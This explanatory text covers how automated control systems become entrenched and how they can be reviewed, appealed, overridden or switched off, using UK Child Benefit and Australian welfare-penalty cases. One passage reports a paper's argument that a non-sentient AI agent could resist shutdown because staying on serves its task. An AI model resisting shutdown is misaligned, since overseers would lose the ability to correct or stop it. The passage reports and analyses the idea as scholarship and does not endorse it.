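# Reviewing, Appealing, Overriding and Switching Off Non-Sentient Automated Control Systems

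## What these systems are and what it means to contest one

An automated control system is software or machinery that makes or carries out decisions in a continuing process. People set it up or supervise it but do not decide each case. Examples include thermostats, railway signals, and systems that pay benefits or score credit. Much of the technology is old and simple. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts both fixed programmed rules and machine learning as automated decision-making, and the term "automated control system" is equally broad.

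An organisation may find it hard to change or remove one of these systems because people, records, contracts and other machines have come to depend on it, even though the system itself has no desire to keep running. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people and responsible bodies to challenge a system or its decisions and get them changed. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions, and the supplier is the organisation that builds or maintains it for the operator.

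### A water tank and a benefit payment

Suppose a waterworks keeps a storage tank between two and three metres full. A float measures the level, and a small computer opens an inlet valve when the level drops below two metres and closes it at three. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives general names for these parts. A sensor measures, a controller applies a control algorithm and a target "set point", and an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) acts on the process. The cycle repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes for as long as the process runs. Staff choose the set points and watch a display, while the controller operates the valve.

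An administrative system has a record in place of the float and a payment in place of the valve. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and a claimant who moves abroad generally loses the right to it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which matched them against passenger data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then opened an enquiry, suspended the payment immediately and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of UK residence.

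This process was only partly automatic. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up the matches in the payroll tax records and dropped 12% of them because the claimant evidently still worked in the UK. For the first full rollout, from August 2025, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it judged the check too complicated for them. The remaining early checks covered other things, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under enquiry, so nobody considered any longer whether the person lived in the UK before stopping the payment.

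HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in that rollout. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so someone who cancelled a trip could look like an emigrant, as could a Northern Ireland resident who flew out of Belfast and came home through Ireland and across the land border. The National Audit Office's press notice on the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning.

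Both systems repeatedly take in a measurement or a record, apply a rule that someone wrote beforehand, and act. They differ in what happens after a mistake. If the tank's valve sticks, the level goes on falling and the float registers the fall. NIST calls this a closed loop, meaning that the output affects the next input. Suspending a mother's Child Benefit changes nothing in her travel record, so the error stands until she or someone else outside the system raises it. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026. In an administrative system, much of the feedback that a sensor provides in a machine comes from calls and appeals by the people affected.

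### Sentience, goals and resistance

People discussing machines that are hard to switch off tend to treat three different properties as one. Sentience is having experiences. Goal-directed behaviour is selecting actions because they bring some result closer. Resistance to shutdown is acting to keep the off switch from working.

Sentience, having a goal and resisting shutdown do not always occur together. A patient who asks doctors to turn off life support is sentient and has a goal, but does not resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats agency as a matter of how a deployed system selects and executes actions in pursuit of a task, and argues that it requires neither consciousness nor human-like intention. A non-sentient agent could therefore still act against a shutdown. A system that is off cannot finish its task, so staying on may become useful as a means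 even though nobody made it a goal. The paper argues that this depends on the system's objective and constraints, and denies that every capable system must behave this way.

The tank controller has a goal only in the limited sense that it has a set point. It has no representation of its own power switch and cannot affect it, since it can only open and close a valve. The Child Benefit match has even less of a goal. Systems of this kind never resist being stopped, and when one is hard to stop, the cause is the people and arrangements around it.

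A non-sentient system has no experiences and therefore no interests that switching it off could harm, so nobody deciding whether to stop it needs to weigh its welfare against that of the claimants. A claimant also cannot persuade the system to make an exception to a 12-week rule, or blame it for the outcome, as she could with an official. She has to reach a person with the power to change the outcome or the rule.

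When a non-sentient system stops a payment, it hurts a family just as much as if someone had intended the harm, and the operator is still responsible. Stopping a system can also do harm, for example, if someone shuts down a waterworks controller and leaves nobody to work the valve.

### Five ways to challenge a system

A *review* examines the whole system rather than one decision. An *appeal* is an affected person's request that the operator or an outside body reconsider one decision and reverse it if it is wrong. In an *override*, a person replaces or blocks a single output while the system keeps running. *Stopping* means halting all or part of the system, and the stop mechanism is the technical means of doing so. A good stop leaves the system and whatever it controls in a safe state, the condition in which they do the least harm. *Decommissioning* is the planned, permanent removal of the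 system, which includes dealing with its records, its dependencies and any unrepaired harm.

The Child Benefit case contains most of these. The pilot's payroll check was an override because staff blocked individual matches before they took effect. Once payments had stopped, claimants could send evidence or, later, confirm their eligibility by telephone. They could also ask for a Mandatory Reconsideration, in which HMRC looks at its decision again, or bring a formal appeal. Of the claims that HMRC eventually confirmed as eligible, it had completed about 76% by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, within about a month of the trouble becoming visible.

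Review came last, in a December internal audit which found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme and that staff had dropped the upfront payroll check at a working-level workshop. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It restored the payroll check as the first step, gave claimants a month to reply before any suspension, and capped new cases at 50 a week. HMRC did not decommission the system, which it estimated had saved £60 million in the first rollout.

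| Means | Who uses it | On what | How fast | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | The operator's auditors, regulators, public audit bodies | The whole system | Months; about four from rollout to internal audit in the Child Benefit case | Put right any one person's case |
| Appeal | An affected person, or someone acting for them | One past decision | Weeks to months | Change the rule for everyone else |
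| Override | Staff who supervise the system | One output | Before the output takes effect, which in a fast control loop may mean milliseconds | Prevent the same error in the next case |
| Stopping | The operator, or a body with power to order it | All or part of the running system | At once for a machine with a working switch; weeks for HMRC's enquiries | Undo past decisions, or do the system's work |
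| Decommissioning | The operator, usually with the supplier | The system, its records, its dependencies and unrepaired harm | Usually months or longer | Bring back skills that staff lost while the system ran |

The difference between review and appeal matters most when designing remedies. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) draw on Australian administrative law, where individuals can challenge decisions about themselves and an ombudsman can investigate faults that no single case reveals. They likewise expect that appeals against algorithmic decisions will correct individual decisions but may miss a bias that runs through all of them, which an audit against stated goals is more likely to find. The Child Benefit case partly supports this. Calls from claimants rose during October 2025, and by mid-October it was clear that many eligible people had lost payments,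 but no claimant could have known that a workshop in May had moved the payroll check.

### What scholars mean by contestability

The academic discussion developed around Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, saw two weaknesses in this protection. It was unclear whether the right covered only decisions made with no human involvement or also those that automated processing had effectively shaped. Even where the right plainly applied, people might lack the information to use it, or the human who intervened might introduce their own biases. Almada proposes *contestability by design*, which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life, from the first plans onward. At a minimum, Almada writes in a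 passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in a given decision.

In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) considers that minimum too low. Sarra endorses contestability as an architectural principle but argues that contesting a decision involves more than getting a human to intervene or objecting to the result.

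The design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned the principle into a framework, which Alfrink (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, condenses to a page. It has five features that belong to the system:

- built-in safeguards, such as a second system that checks the first;
- interactive controls for correcting or overriding outputs;
- explanations;
- a way to request human intervention;
- tools for outside scrutiny, such as documentation and performance indicators.

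Six practices belong to the people who build and run the system. Before development, they set safeguards and acceptance criteria. During design, they take an "agonistic" approach, bringing in people who disagree while the choices are still open. They assure quality during development and again after deployment, when corrections and appeals feed back into the system. They also educate users and submit to third-party oversight. Alfrink and colleagues drew this framework from published research, much of it untested in working systems, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as proof that any of them works. HMRC would have failed several of these checks. It sent a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions to people travelling to European Economic Area countries, and did not ask its own customer service specialists to help write it.

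Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think this conception is too broad. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision, where "revoke" also covers reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. They treat whether anyone should use the system at all as a separate question, which they call *justification*. Justification and contestability require different information and put the burden of proof on different people. Developers and authorities have to show that a system is reliable across a whole population, whereas the person contesting a decision has to find the error in it. The information given to that person only has to be strong enough to trigger a review, not to settle the case.

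*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also covers only the reversal of single decisions, and it defines a wrong decision precisely. Let $y$ be the fact the operator wants to know but cannot observe, with $y=1$ if, say, a claimant is no longer eligible. Ideally, the operator would act when the probability of $y=1$, given the person's true features $x$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In practice it has only an estimate $\hat p$ of that probability and a possibly faulty record $\tilde x$, so the actual decision is $\hat d(\tilde x)=1$ if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$, and $0$ otherwise. A decision is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the one that the true features and true probabilities would warrant, and *normatively contestable* if it differs from $y$.

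A 12-week rule is a crude substitute for such an estimate, but the same distinction applies. The traveller who came home by the land border had a faulty record, and a correct one would have cleared her. A crown servant working overseas can keep Child Benefit, so suspending it is wrong even though the travel record is accurate and the suspicion is reasonable.

Both papers distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which assumes the decision was correct and advises the person on how to get a better result next time. Telling an eligible mother to travel less would be recourse, and it would not correct the error.

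The narrow definition suits appeals well because it focuses on what one person needs to know, but it leaves out regulators, auditors and anyone else who objects to the system as a whole. One interviewee in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, described both regulators pushing back against the information they receive and affected people filing complaints. The wider sense is more useful for systems that are hard to remove, because a person can win every appeal without changing the system that made the errors.

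### Formal authority and practical ability

Individual staff may have formal authority to stop a system but be unable to exercise it. The EDPS notes that people who supervise a system may decline to override it because they fear its recommendation will later prove right, or because they feel unqualified to question it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, also makes them less likely to override it. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) therefore recommends assessing a person's competence, capacity, diligence and independence as well as their authority.

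People who advise on an automated system sometimes lack the authority to change it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Whole organisations can be in the same position as the hesitant employee. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, while finding it ever harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They name six things on which the capacity to intervene depends:

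- whether people can locate the process that needs stopping;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether someone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate the relevant parts;
- how far important functions depend on the system;
- whether there is an independent fallback, meaning people, procedures and equipment that can do the work when the system is off.

Authority is one of six items on Sienicki and Sienicki's list. The list has no weights or measurements, so it cannot be used to rank systems, but it helps explain why HMRC could pause when it did. HMRC was weak on observation because its performance measures tracked compliance and gave little evidence of what claimants were going through. It was strong on dependence because no family relied on HMRC opening new enquiries, and a pause left their payments running. HMRC also has authority over the system that makes those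 payments, but it could not switch that system off for a month without another way to pay 6.9 million families.

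## How a system that never resists becomes hard to remove

HMRC could pause its Child Benefit enquiries quickly because very little depended on them. Many operators cannot pause their systems so easily because more depends on them. Entrenchment is the process by which a system becomes steadily more expensive or difficult to remove, whatever its merits and whether or not anyone intends it.

Social scientists call the general pattern *path dependence*. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because changing course keeps getting harder. The term can also mean little more than that history matters. Pierson's illustration is a large urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and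 repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red to black eventually stabilises, but it can do so at almost any value, and the first few draws affect it far more than the later ones.

An automated control system becomes harder to remove as other systems connect to it, more people use it, staff arrange their work around it, and a supplier holds parts of it. To remove it, somebody would also have to admit that it was a mistake.

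### Other systems connect to it

From the middle of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and fitted electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors' magnetic fields threw off compass readings. Because guns were also gaining range, a small compass error caused a larger error in gunfire. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced another component, the gyrocompass, which fixed the problem. The historian Thomas Hughes, who recounts this episode in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), concluded that deliberate changes to some parts of a technological system often cause unintended malfunctions in others.

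Removing a system can force changes in others that depend on it. Suppose a benefits agency wants to switch off an old eligibility system and finds that the housing office and the school meals service both read its records every night. Each connection made sense at the time, but both organisations now have to change their own software before the agency can switch the system off.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on a 1996 study by Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder to explain when a technology becomes infrastructure. This happens when other people organise their practices around it, need access to it to take part in something, and would face serious disruption if it were replaced. Size alone does not decide this, so a small nightly file can be infrastructure even though a large, isolated computer may not be.

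Star and Ruhleder also observed that infrastructure tends to be invisible until it breaks, which makes it hard for an operator to count a system's dependencies in advance. The sign to watch for is a complaint, after a routine update or a short outage, from a team that appears on nobody's list. The operator can look for such teams earlier by comparing the documented list of recipients with the access logs.

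### More users make it worth more

Some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. Pierson takes four reasons for this from the economist Brian Arthur. High set-up costs reward sticking with one option. People get better at using what they already use. Each user gains when others make the same choice, as a railway does when connecting lines share its track gauge (an example from *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net). People who expect an option to win adopt it early to avoid being left with the loser, which helps it win.

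Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this into a simple model. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. A buyer of the second kind values A at $a + s\,n_A$ and B at $b + s\,n_B$, where $b$ is larger than $a$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $s$ is the gain from each of them. This buyer will nevertheless choose A as soon as

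$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s},$$

that is, once A's lead in users outweighs the buyer's own preference. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and the lead only grows. The order in which people happened to arrive decides which technology gets there first, so the winner need not be the better one. Arthur compares this with an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once nearly everyone keeps left, paying a few drivers a little to keep right will achieve nothing.

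An example with invented numbers shows how users can get stuck on a system they would all like to leave. Five agencies share case-handling system A, which is worth 10 points to each agency plus 1 for every agency using it. System B is worth 14 points to each agency plus 1 for every agency using it, but a lone user gets only the 14 because it has nobody to exchange records with.

- All five stay on A: each gets 10 + 5 = 15.
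- One agency moves to B alone: it gets 14.
- All five move together: each gets 14 + 5 = 19.

All the agencies would gain by leaving A together, but none would gain by leaving alone. A newcomer would make things worse by choosing A, since joining as the sixth user is worth 16 and starting alone on B is worth 14. With only five users on A, two agencies are enough to start a move. They get 16 each on B, and the other three then gain by following. With twenty users on A, each gets 30, and although B's advantage is still 4 points, seventeen would have to move at once before they came out ahead.

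Governments can sometimes arrange such a move. Pierson gives the example of Britain's shift to the metric system, which individual traders could hardly have managed alone. But Pierson warns against making too much of this example, because the costs of switching were fairly low and the main problem was getting everyone to change at the same time.

An operator can detect this kind of lock-in by asking each user organisation whether it would leave the system if no one else did, and whether it would leave if everyone else did. If many answer no to the first question and yes to the second, this suggests they stay because the others do. Another sign is a renewal case based mostly on how many others use the system, with little about how well it works.

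### Staff arrange their work around it

Hughes also retells an argument by the medieval historian Lynn White. Farmers in the dry south of Europe worked square fields with a light plough and two oxen. The heavy, wet soils of the north needed a bigger plough and eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so they pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields with long, narrow strips, and let a village council coordinate the ploughing. Hughes considers White too ready to treat technology as the cause of social change, and the plough was surely not the only reason for the medieval manor. But the story shows what removing a technology can involve, since villagers who wanted the light plough back would have had to redraw their fields and reconsider who made decisions.

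Offices do something similar with forms, job descriptions and targets. The political theorist Langdon Winner called the more troubling version *reverse adaptation*, which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means" (quoted in Hila, 2026, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*). People first use a system because it serves their purpose, and later describe their purpose in terms of what the system can do. The Child Benefit scheme was a mild example, because it could look successful by HMRC's compliance measures while it was harming thousands of people.

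Hila adapts Arthur's equation to show how such a habit can outlast its benefits. The worth of a system to one user is

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + r\,n,$$

where $P$ is the quality of the results, $C$ is the effort of getting them, $n$ is the number of users and $r$ is what each user gains from every other user's adoption. A system that saves effort makes the first term large. Hila's change is to let quality depend on $n$. Past some threshold, quality starts to fall because mistakes spread and people become worse at spotting them. A little calculus on the formula shows why they may carry on regardless: $U$ keeps rising as long as $r$ is greater than the quality lost per unit of effort with each new user. Every individual then has a reason to join while the results get worse for everyone. Hila had generative AI in mind and offers no measurements, so the threshold might be near, distant or absent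 in any real office.

A simple check is to rewrite a team's targets without mentioning the system or anything that only the system produces. "Pay eligible families on time" passes, but "Clear 95% of matches within ten days" fails because there would be no matches without the system. If managers can describe the team's purpose only in terms of the system's output, they will find it hard to judge any replacement, including the old way of doing things.

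### A supplier holds part of it

Switching costs are what a customer must spend or give up to change supplier. For organisations that use AI models, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated conversation history, technical settings with their credentials and access policies, links to other companies' applications, and in-house tests tuned to the behaviour of one model. None of these appears on an invoice, so an operator that pays a modest annual fee can still face very large switching costs.

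Building a system in-house reduces lock-in but does not eliminate it. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) finds that owning the code protects a firm from lock-in to a particular application, but writing that code with AI tools makes the firm dependent on the providers of the models and cloud computing. This dependence is generally weaker, because several providers offer comparable services and the firm can take its code elsewhere. According to the same paper, firms that buy will probably become more locked in as suppliers add AI features that work only within their own products.

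Dependence on a supplier can also make the operator less watchful. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a sequence of choices. The supplier decides how open its system will be to auditing and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The operator adopts the system if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm follows, the regulator needs evidence before it can impose a penalty.

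Monitoring is worth its cost only if the operator can act on what it finds, for example by claiming compensation or credibly threatening to leave. In the model, the operator's recourse is $\delta/(1+s)$, where $\delta$ is the share of its losses it could recover if switching were free and $s$ is the switching cost. Recourse is therefore half of $\delta$ at $s=1$ and a tenth of $\delta$ at $s=9$. A locked-in operator monitors less, so less evidence reaches the regulator, and the supplier, expecting fewer penalties, puts less effort into prevention. Whether or not the operator is locked in, the supplier meets exactly the minimum standard of auditability, because exceeding it costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the paperwork looks the same in both cases.

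Burnat and Davidson model a system with a 60% chance of causing harm if the supplier does nothing. The supplier's efforts reduce that chance to 37% when the switching cost is high and 27% when it is low. Combining the low switching cost with strong independent auditing reduces the chance of harm to zero. This last result comes from the auditing, because under the paper's formula, auditing at less than half the assumed strength would eliminate the harm however locked in the operator was. The numbers are illustrative, and the model has a single supplier with no reputation to protect, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Burnat and Davidson also caution that auditors may treat their checks as a formality.

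They suggest measuring lock-in by the number of tools that work with only one provider, the portability of file and prompt formats, the cost of retraining, and whether customers have switched. An operator could also test it by asking the supplier for a complete export of the data and rules, giving it to a competitor, and seeing how much of it the competitor can load. A fall in monitoring while every compliance document stays up to date is a sign of the process Burnat and Davidson describe.

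Customers do sometimes leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The paper concludes that switching costs slow such moves but don't prevent them when the difference in price and performance is big enough. A public agency with a long contract and a statutory duty to keep paying people has less freedom to switch than a start-up, but it also has to weigh the cost of switching against the gains in price and performance.

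### Somebody would have to admit a mistake

In 1981 an adviser urged David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to address Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson uses the remark to explain why public bodies stay on a path they might do better to leave. The burdens of switching come early and fall on the people now in charge, while the benefits come later and go to their successors.

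Stockman was avoiding an expense rather than hiding an error. An official who approved a faulty system has a further reason to wait, because removing it means admitting publicly that the money was wasted or that people were harmed. Pierson's account of political learning suggests that such an official need not be dishonest. When results are hard to measure and harder to attribute to any one cause, as they are in public life, people tend to absorb information that fits their existing beliefs and filter out the rest. The official may then see a rise in complaints as a communications problem, or as proof that the system is catching cheats.

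Some arrangements are hard to reverse because their designers wanted them to be. Politicians expect their rivals to take office eventually and may write rules to bind those rivals. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe's observation that designers who do this often lose control of their own creation too. A minister who writes an automated rule into primary legislation, when a departmental instruction would have been enough, makes the rule harder for the next minister to change but also harder to correct quickly.

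This motive is harder to detect than a nightly file transfer because nobody records it, but there are indirect signs. Staff settle complaints one at a time without changing the rule. A promised evaluation is repeatedly postponed. People defend the system by citing what it has already cost. The person who approved the system also decides whether the evidence against it is good enough, which is the easiest of these problems to fix. None of these signs proves bad faith, and organisations do not always act on the motive. HMRC paused its enquiries even though the scheme appeared to be saving money.

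### What waiting does to the decision

Hughes calls the combined effect *technological momentum*, as the blog post *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how a growing system takes in more of its surroundings, as when a large company buys its smaller suppliers and tries to control its workers' unions. Each step protects the system against accidents and opponents, and brings in more people who would lose something if the system were removed.

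Suppose, as a second invented example, that a system does £2 million more harm than good every year. Removing it would cost £1 million at launch, and each year in use adds £1.5 million, as other systems connect to it and staff lose practice in the old procedure. After $t$ years, removal costs £$(1 + 1.5t)$ million. An operator that looks $H$ years ahead compares this with the £$2H$ million of net harm that removal would avoid.

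With a three-year horizon, the harm avoided is £6 million. Removal is worth doing in year 3, when it costs £5.5 million, but not in year 4, when it costs £7 million. If the operator waits that extra year to be sure of its evidence, removal is no longer worth doing.

| How far ahead the operator looks | Last year in which removal pays if the operator bears all the harm | Last year in which removal pays if the operator bears a quarter of it |
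|---|---|---|
| 1 year | At launch | Never |
| 3 years | Year 3 | At launch |
| 5 years | Year 5 | At launch |
| 10 years | Year 12 | Year 2 |

The last column matters because operators rarely bear all the harm. When HMRC wrongly suspends a payment, the family goes without the money, while HMRC mostly pays for telephone calls and staff time. Suppose an official in year 4 looks three years ahead and counts only the quarter of the harm that the department bears. The official compares £1.5 million with £7 million and leaves the system alone. An auditor who looks ten years ahead and counts everybody's losses would, with equally correct arithmetic, compare £20 million with £7 million and remove the system immediately.

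The official's successor, using the same three years and the same quarter share, will find an even weaker case for removal. A series of short-sighted decisions, each defensible on its own terms, can therefore keep a harmful system running indefinitely. Making the operator compensate the people it harms would move it from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one, and requiring it to look further ahead would move it down the table.

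In practice, removal costs jump when an operator signs a long contract and fall when it ends, rather than rising steadily, so the months before a renewal are a good time to decide. Costs may also soon rise more slowly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can take over much of the labour of migration, such as matching one database's fields to another's and testing the new connections. If that halved the yearly increase in the example, to £0.75 million, removal on a three-year horizon would pay until year 6. According to the paper, lock-in is likely to persist where customers cannot export their data or where partners refuse to move. Cheaper labour would not help the five agencies on system A if each is waiting for the others to move.

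A system may become easier to adopt over time even as it becomes harder to remove. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a mathematical model of how health services take up AI, describes a "cost ratchet" in which every attempt at adoption that passes a certain threshold permanently lowers the cost of the next, even if the attempt fails. After several failed pilots, another can succeed simply because the earlier ones lowered the cost, and the system then stays. This is good when the system is useful, but opponents of a harmful system have to defeat every attempt, since one success is enough to establish it.

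The most direct sign of entrenchment, whichever mechanism is responsible, is that the estimated cost of removal keeps rising while the benefits do not. An operator can check for this by obtaining an estimate before launch and repeating it every year with the same method.

### Is it entrenched or just useful?

People depend on water pumps and payroll software because these things work. Someone could reasonably object that the difficulty of removing a system shows only that it does a lot of good, and that calling this "entrenchment" makes success sound like a problem.

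The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a related case, which Pierson discusses at length, against the literature on path dependence. They argued that if a better option exists, investors can profit by backing it, even if they lose money at first. Markets should therefore correct most mistakes that can feasibly be corrected. And if nobody could have known better at the time, it is unfair to call the outcome inefficient.

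Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between products. It is much weaker for public institutions, which seldom have competitors to take their customers when they perform badly. A mother whose Child Benefit stops cannot take her claim to another tax authority. So although survival in a competitive market is some evidence that commercial software is good, a benefits system's survival is very little evidence either way.

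The objection is right that dependence alone proves nothing. An operator needs to distinguish justified reliance on a system from reliance that has merely built up, and four tests seem workable.

The operator can repeat the choice from scratch by asking people who had no part in the original decision to compare the system with its alternatives as if none were already in place, ignoring the cost of switching. The float and valve in the water tank would probably be chosen again. System A would lose, since five agencies starting afresh would all pick B.

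Removing a system has two drawbacks. People lose the service, and someone has to unwind the system by converting files, ending contracts and rewriting other systems. If HMRC switched off the system that pays Child Benefit and had no substitute, nearly all of the damage would be lost service. Where unwinding is the larger drawback, the system stays because it is hard to remove rather than because of its merits. Money already spent is part of neither drawback, but Pierson points out that past investment in skills and working relationships often continues to yield benefits, so it is a mistake to write it all off as sunk.

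Users who rely on a system because it performs well should rely on it less when it performs worse. If the error rate doubles and nobody reduces their use, renegotiates the contract or pays for a second check, something other than performance is keeping the system in use.

Reviews of a system should include the people affected by its errors. Staff may find the system indispensable because it saves them work, while the people it makes decisions about spend their own time proving it wrong. Both groups are describing their experience truthfully, but a survey of staff alone would make the reliance look justified.

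A system can pass some of these tests and fail others, and failing does not always mean that it should be removed. If moving to B took 5 points from each of the five agencies, moving together would leave them with 14 instead of 15, and they would be right to stay on the worse system. But they could try to reduce the loss that keeps them there, for instance by agreeing on a common file format before the next contract. Large systems do decline eventually. Sovacool and colleagues, who study electricity grids and other large technical systems, ask what happens to such systems after they have gained momentum, a stage that earlier accounts had left rather unclear.

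## Reviewing a system that is already in use

HMRC's internal auditors examined its Child Benefit checks about four months after the rollout. Many systems run far longer before anyone examines them as a whole, and by then the operator may have fewer affordable options.

A review of a running system has seven steps:

1. Find the system and record what it does.
2. Settle in advance what will start a review: a date, a change in the law, a pattern of complaints or an incident.
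3. Choose a reviewer who is independent of the people running the system.
4. Give the reviewer access to the code, the logs and the staff.
5. Test the system.
6. Decide whether to keep, repair, restrict, pause or retire it.
7. Check that the decision took effect.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated scheme for penalising unemployed people who miss appointments or don't complete other required tasks. It failed at most of these steps, and official investigators have documented the failures in unusual detail.

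### Finding the system

Governments have started by listing the systems they use. The United States has required federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI since December 2020, and Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations.

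Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems served internal users and that the entries mostly described technical functions and gains in efficiency. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify their data. Some called a system a pilot or an experiment, which at least warns readers that it may be unreliable, but others described sorting or summarising tasks without mentioning that the system could make mistakes. The entries also revealed little about the training and judgement of the staff who use the systems. The researchers conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can use it to learn that a system exists but not to challenge it.

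The study examined what departments wrote and did not test the systems, so a department that left out its appeal procedure may still have a good one. But a claimant who reads the entry will not find it. None of the fields the study lists records an error rate, the date of the last review or where to complain.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose four questions for testing any such instrument: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. The first two concern what the state records, and the last two what a person can do. In North Carolina, they found that record-keeping duties were in force but AI-specific rights to challenge and correction remained advisory. One state policy tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right. At the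 federal level, a 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 likewise kept the inventory but dropped both duties.

A register can still be a good start for a reviewer if the operator adds columns for the section of law that each system applies, the date when somebody last checked the system against that law, the organisations that receive its output, and the official who can pause it. The register should also include old software with fixed rules, because an inventory limited to AI could easily omit the Targeted Compliance Framework, which cancelled payments without using machine learning.

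### A law that changed and software that did not

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, imposes the penalties. Most job seekers also deal with a contracted employment services provider, which sets their tasks and reports their failures. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet their requirements, job seekers enter the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, Services Australia cancels their payment, and they go four weeks without money and have to apply again.

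The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what went wrong at that last stage. Until 8 April 2022, if an official found no reasonable excuse for the third failure, the law required the Secretary, who heads the department, to impose the penalty. The official recorded the failure and the software cancelled the payment. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The agencies changed neither the software nor the procedure, and recording a failure still cancelled the payment automatically. By July 2024 they had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

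In April 2021, while the bill was in draft, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them, and Services Australia dropped the matter. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment.

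Later quality checks relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested new software releases against its business rules, which were the written instructions for the program. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that these tests ever compared the program with the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they had no reason to flag them.

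### What starts a review, and what happens if nobody holds one

A change in the law should have triggered a review here, but did not because people decided that the change did not matter. A safer rule would leave less to judgement by requiring someone to compare the new wording with the program whenever a section that the software applies is amended, whatever the amendment was meant to achieve.

Checks on new legislation may not be enough. According to guidance from OPC (2026), the Australian office that drafts government bills, Senate committees look closely at provisions authorising automated decisions, including whether a system would apply fixed criteria inflexibly where the law calls for judgement. The 2022 amendment changed a word in a section that software was already applying. It did not authorise any automation, so a committee looking for new powers to automate could have missed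 it.

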